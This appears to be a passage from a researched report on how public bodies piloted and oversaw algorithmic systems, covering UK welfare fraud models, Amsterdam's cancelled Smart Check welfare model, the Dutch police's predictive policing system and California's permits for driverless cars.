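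Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that the head of Universal Credit said "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". In one sense this is true, because a model that treated every request alike would detect fraud no better than chance. But it doesn't justify flagging people on weak evidence, as the figures for older claimants and couples suggest the model does.

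### More models and a new law

DWP had four more models in development in October 2025, according to the National Audit Office. Three look for undeclared savings, self-employed earnings or a live-in partner, and DWP had been working on them since 2022–23. The fourth is meant to help find and correct fraud and error in existing claims. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says internal analyses of several pilot models also found disparities between groups.

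IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that in November 2026 DWP was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for "targeted case reviews". DWP again says that staff will make all the decisions. Staff carried out 1.15 million of these reviews between August 2022 and March 2025. About 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, fewer than the 24% DWP had expected, so there is a good case for choosing claims better. But unfair selection here could affect far more money than an advance of a few hundred pounds, because a review can change someone's regular income.

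The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives DWP another source of leads. Banks must share data that helps DWP identify possible overpayments, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Under the Act, an independent person reviews DWP's use of this power each year, and the report goes to Parliament. Ministers also promised that a person would make any benefit decision that followed from the bank data.

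The independent reviewer's duty to report covers the bank-data power but not the advances model. The reviewer would be a stronger check than the model has had, because the reporting duty would not depend on DWP's willingness to publish. Outside scrutiny of the model still depends largely on auditors, MPs and freedom of information requests.

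## Smart Check in Amsterdam: a pilot that ended the project

Pilots in London, France, Australia and Britain led to wider use, but Amsterdam's led the city to cancel the project. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. It tested the model for bias, took outside advice and published a description, then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, a member of the city's executive, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate.

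### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home, which may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

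Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's choice of whom to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. As Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains, people who receive too much benefit have to pay it back, so the city saw early checks as a way to protect them.

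Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after the tax authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that scores each input separately (and sometimes pairs of inputs) and adds the scores together. In an invented example, an applicant's earlier benefits add 0.5, several registered addresses add 0.3, and the amount of savings subtracts 0.4. The model converts the total, 0.4, into a risk score of about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Staff can see which facts raised the score and by how much, which is much harder with most machine-learning models.

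The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, identifies two weaknesses in these data. The label "investigation worthy" was partly subjective, so the model could learn the prejudices of past staff. Also, more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

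### The safeguards and the first objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Officials assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. The city also had its own guide to bias in models, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022).

City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, and held two more meetings with it. In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. It objected to inputs such as year of birth, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

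Before the pilot, the city described Smart Check in a public register entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, which sets out three steps of human review. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it if so, and a third made the final decision. Staff received training and were told not to trust the model too much. They could also refer unflagged applications for investigation.

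The first of those steps could spare some people an unnecessary investigation. The city ended the project after the pilot, so no one knows how well that step would have worked in permanent use.

The entry presented the evidence less carefully. It described the model to the public as better than staff at choosing cases and as treating groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. Those claims came from earlier tests, and the pilot was supposed to check whether they were true in practice.

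The city would judge the pilot by whether the model treated applicants without bias and whether it detected problems better than caseworkers did. Neither criterion seems to have had a numerical pass mark, which Yeung and Li would have wanted set in advance.

### The first test and the attempt to remove bias

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This "pre-pilot" was a cheap and safe way to find faults, and it found some:

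- People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens.
- People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected as people with a Western one.
- Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly selected than women.

The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city could easily have assumed that its existing process was fair.

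To correct the bias against foreign nationals, the data scientists used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 500 people of each nationality group, and that staff had judged 200 of the Western group and 300 of the non-Western group worth investigating:

| Past judgment | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
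|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 200 cases × 1.25 = 250 | 300 cases × 0.83 = 250 |
| Not worth investigating | 300 cases × 0.83 = 250 | 200 cases × 1.25 = 250 |

After reweighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so inputs that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model. The city needs people's nationalities to calculate the weights, but the finished model can score an application without them.

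On the pre-pilot data, the correction made the share of people wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western nationals, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct other biases. The gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

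Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem. He wrote that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or only against those in certain neighbourhoods. Each added characteristic makes the groups smaller and such biases harder to detect.

### How two fairness measures can disagree

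A model can look biased against one group by one measure and against another group by a different measure, even though the results are the same. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the city's first model that show this. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, they work out roughly as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 346 | 530 |
| People wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
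| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first percentage, because a larger share of them were wrongly flagged, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the second, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong.

The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, and it thought the second reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. The choice was reasonable, since an unnecessary investigation can be very stressful. But the first measure has a weakness, because it divides by all applicants, including those whose applications did need investigating. Someone who has filled in the form correctly might care more about the risk to people like them. Among those applicants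 the gap was much larger, with the model flagging 26% of the Dutch and 44% of the non-Dutch.

Could the city have satisfied everyone? Suppose it had adjusted the model to flag 400 people in each group, 140 of them wrongly. Both percentages in the table would then be equal. But the published figures imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants did not need investigating, compared with about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The model would therefore wrongly flag 26% of the first group and 35% of the second. As long as the groups differ in how many applications need investigating, an imperfect model cannot be equal by every measure. (Some of that difference may itself come from biased judgments by staff, which no formula can detect.)

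Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which mistakes matter most. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought politicians should debate questions like this. But the council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

### What happened with real applicants

The pilot seems to have begun in April 2023 with a limited group, although accounts differ on the dates. From June to August the model screened every new application.

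Smart Check was meant to flag fewer people for investigation, but it flagged more, which created more work and more intrusion. The applications it flagged were about as likely to need investigating as those chosen by caseworkers.

The model probably flagged so many applications because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, a far higher share than among actual applications. If half of all applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 could mean a 56% chance that a given one did. If only 7% deserved it, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 9%. The city could have dealt with this by raising the threshold.

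The bias was harder to explain. In the first test, the model had been biased against men and foreign nationals. Now women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreign nationals. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it can't easily explain the change for women. The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women in the pre-pilot data. The same model wrongly flagged women more often with live applications, so something else must have changed, such as the mix of applicants or how staff judged their cases.

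Chance could also explain the gap between women and men. Suppose that equal numbers of each applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 people, 44 women and 36 men, a gap of 22%. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than 40% of the time. If 400 people had been wrongly flagged, it would do so only about 5% of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap by nationality, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

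The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures for this, whereas Lighthouse Reports analysed results that the city had calculated from the pilot data, so the journalists' account is more convincing on performance. But because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, neither account could fully compare the two methods on the same applications. If caseworkers had independently screened a random half of the applications, the city would have had a much clearer answer.

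### Why the city was able to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city and its council to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month the alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council he had decided to stop the project because the city could not be certain of meeting its condition of preventing unintended discrimination. Council members held a technical session on the results in March 2024 and agreed with his decision on 17 April.

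The condition put the burden of proof on the model's supporters. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not definitely say that the model was not discriminating. Amsterdam treated inconclusive results as a reason to stop, whereas supporters of video surveillance in France used them to argue for a longer trial. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, which would at least have given them more data on whether the bias was real.

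Taken literally, though, certainty is an impossible standard, because no test can prove that a model treats every possible group fairly. The caseworkers would not have met that standard either. A better condition would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups and the amount of data needed to measure it. The city might still have cancelled the project, but the requirements for a successful model would have been clearer.

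Politics made it easier to apply the condition strictly, because another biased welfare algorithm would have been very damaging after the childcare scandal. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city's audit office had also just urged the executive itself to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms. The executive accepted this in its reply of 10 October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms. So a politician who would have to answer for the result made the decision, while the people who had built the model wanted to continue.

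The city also lost little by stopping the project. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Its own staff had developed the model, and caseworkers could go back to a job they had been doing only months earlier. The projected savings of €2.4 million a year had not yet begun, so the city did not have to replace them. Australia's government, by contrast, had put the expected income from robodebt in its budget before the pilot began. If Amsterdam had used Smart Check for five years and cut caseworker jobs, the same test results might have led the city to repair the system instead of cancelling it.

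### Success, or a warning ignored?

On one reading, this is how a pilot should work. The city stated its goals, tested the model first where it could do no harm, measured the results with real applicants and stopped when they were poor. It also gave journalists the model's code and ran their analyses on data it could not legally share. Few public bodies are as open about their failures, and other cities can learn from Amsterdam's.

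The critics had advised against the project 20 months earlier. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate. Because the city ignored that advice, it spent more money and exposed real applicants to a model that flagged too many of them. IJmker recalled talking with a colleague about other uses for the money, such as hiring more staff for personal contact with the people the city was trying to reach.

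Both readings are partly right, but about different parts of the project. The bias tests on past applications were worthwhile even if the critics were right about the model, because they harmed nobody and showed that the caseworkers were biased too. The live pilot is harder to defend. By then the city knew that its first model had been biased and that it had tested the correction only on past data. It could have run the corrected model alongside caseworkers for several months without letting its scores affect anyone, which would probably have exposed most of the same problems.

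No result, however accurate the model, could have answered the critics' deeper objection. The council thought it disproportionate to profile every applicant to find a few cases of fraud, and de Zwart doubted that governments should use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. The consultation improved the model, but the council, like the London Policing Ethics Panel, could only advise. The city let the council influence which inputs the model used, but not whether to have a model.

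Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping the project meant returning to caseworkers who had their own biases. Their errors had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Cancelling Smart Check avoided the risk of automating unfair treatment across the city, but it did not make the existing process fairer.

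### What Amsterdam uses instead

Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Amsterdam said that a person always decides on an application and a second person checks the decision. The city also planned to pilot random checks alongside those prompted by signs of a problem, to see whether bias affected whom staff investigated. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Britain's welfare department has published no results by group from random checks on its fraud model.

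Amsterdam has also reduced checks and penalties for mistakes. Since September 2024, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024), the city has imposed penalties only for deliberate failures to report information. Under rules in force since March 2025 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), it will ask applicants for further evidence only if one of five conditions applies. These include a mismatch with official records, owning a home, and reapplying within a year after an investigation ended an earlier benefit.

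Some of these conditions resemble the model's inputs on assets and earlier benefits. But applicants can read them in advance and argue that they do not apply, which is harder with a score made up of 15 parts. Fixed rules can still affect some groups more than others, so they also need testing for bias.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. It still uses algorithms to help people on low incomes. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* records that, since July 2025, software has picked out requests for local tax relief that meet the conditions, and an employee makes the final decision. De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The tax tool is a small step in that direction, although it can only help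 people who have already asked for relief.

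## The Dutch Crime Anticipation System: national use of a predictive policing tool

Amsterdam's police had been using their own prediction system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), for about ten years when the city cancelled Smart Check in 2023. CAS estimated where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely, so officers could patrol there. The police introduced it nationally in 2017, after an evaluation had found no sign that it reduced burglary. They stopped using it in December 2025, when it was still unclear exactly what it added to their work.

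### From crime records to a patrol map

CAS divided the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres. The national Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* describes the last version, which counted how many incidents of a certain crime had happened in or around each square over 12 weeks and how many known suspects of that crime lived nearby. A logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event, turned these counts into a risk for the near future.

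The model adds up weighted inputs to get a score *s*, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). In an invented example, a square with a score of −4 has a 1.8% chance of a burglary. If another recent burglary nearby adds 0.5 to the score, the chance rises to 2.9%.

For each eight-hour block, police teams saw a map of the riskiest squares. *Predictive policing*, a Dutch Police Academy evaluation by Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and Den Hengst (2017), explains that the map showed only the top 3% of squares because officers cannot patrol a whole city at once. In Amsterdam, those squares contained 13.5% of burglaries, 4.5 times as many as expected by chance.

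Chance is a weak baseline, though, because no police force patrols at random. Comparing CAS with a map drawn by experienced local officers would have been more useful, particularly because the teams in the later pilot found most CAS forecasts unsurprising.

The police also counted "near hits", burglaries in a square next to a flagged one. This raised the success rate to 30.6% in the evaluation and to about 40% in an earlier police analysis. But each square has eight neighbours, so if the flagged squares were all far apart, they and their neighbours would cover 27% of the map, and a 30.6% success rate would be hardly better than chance. Risky squares tend to cluster, so the true area was probably smaller, but Mali and colleagues could not say by how much.

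Even good burglary forecasts rarely lead officers to a burglar. *CAS*, a presentation by the system's designer, Willems, reports 8,257 domestic burglaries in Amsterdam in 2013. If 13.5% of them fell in flagged squares, there was about one burglary per eight-hour block across all those squares combined. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from deterrence, which officers can't see and evaluators find hard to measure.

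### How patrols change the data

CAS learned from police records, which include only the crimes that someone reports or an officer notices. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) points out that fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States were reported to the police in 2022, and that some groups report more often than others. A map of recorded crime can therefore misrepresent where crime happens even before police use it to plan patrols.

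Patrols can then make the crime records more misleading. Suppose two areas each have 100 offences a year, and residents report 40 in each. The police patrol area A because it happened to have slightly more reports the year before, and officers there notice another 20 offences. The records now show 60 offences in A and 40 in B, so a model trained on them would rate A as 50% riskier. The patrols return to A, and nobody collects the evidence from B that would correct the mistake.

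This problem affects some crimes more than others. Drug dealing mostly enters the records when the police look for it, whereas burglary victims often call the police themselves, regardless of where officers patrol, so burglary forecasts are less exposed. But CAS also counted known suspects living nearby, and whom the police suspect depends partly on where they have looked. The opposite error is also possible. If patrols prevent burglaries in a square, the records will make it look safe, and police following the forecasts may patrol elsewhere.

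A model can allow for some of this if its data include where the patrols went. Mali and colleagues recommended that the police record what they did in response to forecasts and build those records into CAS. The inputs listed for the last version include no such records, so the police seem either not to have followed this advice or to have stopped following it later.

### The pilot of 2015–16

The Amsterdam police began using CAS in 2013, first in the suburb of Amstelveen and then across their region. The national pilot focused on burglary and ran in four police teams elsewhere from mid-October 2015 to 1 February 2016. Reinder Doeleman, who headed the Amsterdam police's information department, saw the pilot partly as a way to introduce predictive policing outside his region, and he also commissioned the evaluation.

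The four teams received a reduced version of the system. The national database held only about a third of the variables that CAS used in Amsterdam, so past crime largely determined the forecasts. The evaluators could not establish whether the Amsterdam accuracy figures applied to the pilot areas.

According to the pilot plan, burglary was supposed to fall faster, or rise more slowly, in the four teams than in teams without CAS. The evaluators dropped that comparison because they thought that areas differed too much in population and crime. They compared each team's figures for September to February with the same months a year earlier, and set the changes against the national trend:

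| Team | How it used the forecasts | Average monthly change in burglaries |
|---|---|---|
| Enschede | Maps and briefing notices as part of ordinary work | −8.9% |
| Groningen-Noord | Whole shifts devoted to the forecasts | −7.8% |
| Hoorn | Neighbourhood officers wrote assignments, which supervisors often did not issue | −5.2% |
| Hoefkade (The Hague) | An information booklet for two officers at most, and often for none | +8.6% |
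| Netherlands | | −13.9% |

All four teams did worse than the country as a whole. Total crime fell faster than the national average in two of their areas, but the evaluators doubted that CAS had contributed to this. They found no indication of the expected effects.

This was weak evidence that CAS could not work. About ten of the 26 weeks in the comparison fell outside the pilot, which would have diluted any effect. The numbers were probably also small, and a team with 200 burglaries in six months could easily see a 10% change from one year to the next by chance. The pilot also coincided with the police's annual winter campaign against burglary, so CAS had to achieve a reduction beyond what that extra effort already produced.

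The bigger problem was that the forecasts hardly changed what officers did. Information staff were meant to work out why a square was risky and suggest a response. Instead they mostly added details of past burglaries to confirm the forecast, and the usual response was extra patrols. Groningen-Noord tried to move officers to the late shift, when the risk was highest. Its regional leadership allowed it to depart from working-hours law if necessary, but planners and officers refused to cooperate.

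Nearly 80% of the officers who answered a survey thought predictive policing was relevant to their work, yet only 13% would have missed the information if they had not received it. About a third wanted to continue with it, a fifth definitely did not, and most of the others had no strong opinion. American officers have ignored forecasts too. The Markup found that police in Plainfield, New Jersey, reported visiting 129 of the 23,760 locations their software flagged.

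### National use after a disappointing evaluation

The Police Academy published its evaluation report in February 2017. On 23 May, HSD Foundation's *National Police Able to Predict Crime with New Big Data System* (2017) announced that the national police were introducing CAS. The exact date of that decision is unclear. Expansion had already begun during the pilot, when several other police teams adopted CAS.

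National use was consistent with the evaluators' main advice. Mali and colleagues wrote that the police should now ask how to introduce predictive policing, rather than whether to. They regarded it as almost unstoppable and admitted that they shared the enthusiasm for it. They argued that the teams had used only a small part of the system's potential, so the disappointing results showed what the police needed to improve.

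That argument supports a second trial, comparing teams that follow the forecasts with similar teams that do not, but it is weak grounds for national use because it assumes the forecasts would have worked if teams had used them. By contrast, the French supporters of video surveillance asked only for a longer experiment with a new end date.

The evaluators had attached 16 recommendations to their advice. The first was to choose a system quickly, and they suggested comparing the performance and cost of the available products. The police chose quickly, but it is unclear whether they compared the products.

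### Fewer inputs and more types of crime

The inputs changed the most after 2017. VICE (2020) reported that earlier versions of CAS used neighbourhood statistics, including the numbers of one-parent households, people on benefits and "non-Western immigrants". Such data could make an area look risky because of who lived there. Amnesty International warned that CAS could adopt and reinforce existing prejudices.

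The police stopped using neighbourhood statistics after 2022, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026), which contains a member of parliament's questions and the justice minister's answers. The minister said the police had changed the algorithm several times, partly because of such concerns. Dropping the statistics strengthened a safeguard during national use, but only after about five years.

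After those statistics were removed, a neighbourhood's score was still linked to its residents. The register lists the number of suspects living nearby as an input, but the minister did not mention it when he told parliament that the crime data came from reports by citizens and businesses. If the police had investigated some groups more than others, that difference could affect the forecasts through the suspect count.

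The pilot tested burglary forecasts, but in the last version of CAS each team could request maps for up to four types of crime. Website voor de politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing* describes how police in Utrecht used CAS in 2018 to look at break-ins to parked cars. The police had made no clear promise to limit CAS to burglary, but the pilot provided no evidence on how well it would work for other crimes.

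Officers kept their discretion throughout. Information staff combined the forecasts with other police information and recommended where to send officers, and the team decided. The police also applied CAS only to places and never used it to score individuals. According to the minister, a forecast alone could not justify checking anyone, because each check needed its own legal basis.

These limits protected people from some of the worst uses of a prediction, but they did not determine whom the police would watch more closely. An officer needs a reason to stop someone, and is more likely to find one in a street they are patrolling because of the map. The minister accepted that CAS might have led to more intensive surveillance in some neighbourhoods. When El Abassi asked how many people the police had approached solely because of an area's risk score, the minister gave no number.

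### Why CAS ended in 2025

In June 2024 the Algorithm Register still listed CAS as in use. The police began phasing it out on 1 December 2025 and updated the entry that month. The change attracted little attention until February 2026, when the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly abandoned the system.

The minister explained that about a year and a half earlier, the police had started to check their algorithms more systematically against legal, technical and ethical standards. The criteria set for CAS no longer met those standards, and the police decided that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than the system was worth. The minister said that CAS had helped several teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear. He also said the police had received no indication of actual discrimination.

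El Abassi had asked whether it was true that CAS had no clear goals, measurable criteria for success or formal quality standards. The minister did not deny it, but replied that the results of preventive measures are generally hard to measure. That is true, but the police had ten years to try, with teams across the whole country. They could, for example, have given the forecasts to randomly chosen teams first and compared burglary rates before the others received them. Introducing CAS nationally removed the easiest comparison because it left fewer teams without the system.

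The new checks did what the 2017 evaluation had not, perhaps because the later review was meant to determine whether CAS was good enough to keep, whereas the Police Academy had studied how to make better use of it.

### Pittsburgh's shorter pilot

Pittsburgh started a predictive policing pilot in 2017. It had ended by 2020, and the city council then voted to ban the practice. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that critics had campaigned against, and they count the pilot among the 24 that were abandoned. They define abandonment as giving up a system because of actual or potential harm, and caution that organisations may have had reasons they did not make public. CAS fits that definition less well, because the stated reason for ending it was that it wasn't worth repairing.

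The council's vote cannot have caused the Pittsburgh pilot to end, because it came afterwards. It mattered for later systems, since the police could no longer decide for themselves whether to use them. The Dutch police, by contrast, used CAS under their general powers, and introduced and dropped it through internal decisions. They could adopt a successor in much the same way if it met the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and the minister saw no need for further restrictions.

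Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but timing probably made it easier for Pittsburgh to stop. Its system was still a pilot, whereas CAS had begun to spread before anyone had evaluated it. The Dutch pilot also had no rule for what the police would do if burglary did not fall faster with CAS than without it, as the plan predicted it would. If the plan had made national use depend on that prediction coming true, the police would have had to run a better trial in 2017, give up the system, or explain publicly why they were going ahead anyway.

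## Driverless cars in California: a permit for each stage

The Dutch police decided internally to adopt and later drop their prediction system, but a driverless car company in California needs a state permit to test on public roads, another to remove the driver, and more to charge for rides. The state can also withdraw permission. In 2023 it stopped Cruise from running driverless cars at all, and in November 2026 it ordered Waymo off the freeways.

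### Three stages and two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which cars may drive themselves. It updated its rules in April 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and then applies for a deployment permit, which allows routine public use. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

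Members of the public may ride in a test car, but the company can't charge them. To run a taxi service, it also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport. The Commission's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* includes an active DMV deployment permit among its conditions, so a company that loses that permit also loses its driverless taxi business. The two approvals can come at different times. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, but the company still had to wait for the Commission's approval before it could open in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

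The permits also limit the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Waymo received the first permit for testing without a driver in October 2018. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), it covered a marked area and allowed driving by day and night on city streets, rural roads and 65 mph highways. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment requires a company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their limits, including any weather limits. The company must drive another 25,000 test miles, update its safety case and wait for approval before it adds an area or type of road, extends the hours or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph.

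Few companies get through all the stages. A California State Assembly committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that had received a permit to test without one, and three that had ever received a permit to deploy cars without a human driver. Some of the others may have run out of money or interest, so the numbers don't show how many the DMV would have turned down.

### Reporting duties before and after deployment

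| | Testing | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No routine report |
| Cars that get stuck in traffic | Required | Quarterly |
| System failures | Required | Quarterly |
| Collisions | Required | Required, on the federal timetable |
| Violations noted by police | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

The biggest difference is in hard braking. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing defines hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The rule applies on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

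Data on hard braking can alert a regulator to near misses, which are much more common than crashes. The DMV asks for 12 months of this data when a company applies to deploy, but stops collecting it routinely once the cars enter public service. Although approval is some evidence that a system needs less monitoring, rare faults show up only over many miles, and most miles are driven in public service. All the companies together logged about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, while Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, by the Assembly committee's count. The DMV can still request braking data after an incident, but that is too late for the data to warn of it.

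### What Cruise told the DMV

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and General Motors' Cruise charge for rides at all hours across San Francisco. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and the company agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

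The DMV set out its account of what followed in its suspension order:

- **3 October.** Cruise met DMV officials and showed them video of the crash. The footage they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that it had moved again.
- **13 October.** The DMV received the rest of the video. It had learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked Cruise for the footage.
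- **24 October.** The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver. It cited the risk to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information.

Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it but that internet problems had probably interfered. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud, although many people at Cruise already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone had intended to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the national road safety regulator. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis soon afterwards, as Police1 noted.

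The DMV acted 11 days after it got the full video. The process was weakest earlier, when the DMV depended on Cruise to describe the crash. The present rules only partly address this. A company must keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but in the Cruise case the most important movement came after the collision. Officials can request more data, but only if they know it exists.

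### Waymo and the freeway closures

Before 2026, the DMV's only formal power over a company's driving was to stop it completely, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The cut in Cruise's fleet had needed the company's agreement. Under the new rules, the DMV can also reduce a fleet, close off an area or type of road, shorten operating hours, or require a person in the car. The DMV soon had reason to use these powers against Waymo.

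In 2025, Waymo extended its public service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars were involved in 13 incidents at construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May 2026. One passenger, quoted by SFist (2026), said his car had sped up among construction trucks and "blasted through cones". Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update in June, and resumed the rides later in the year.

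On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the order covers driverless testing as well as public service.

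The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard", which under its rules means that someone is substantially likely to be severely injured before an investigation can finish. It said the closure incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

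Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. It also suspended freeway rides in other states, where California's DMV has no authority. This left freeway rides suspended in all five areas that had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo still offers rides on city streets and tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

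To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV has given no date for a decision, and the restriction appears to still be in place as of early December.

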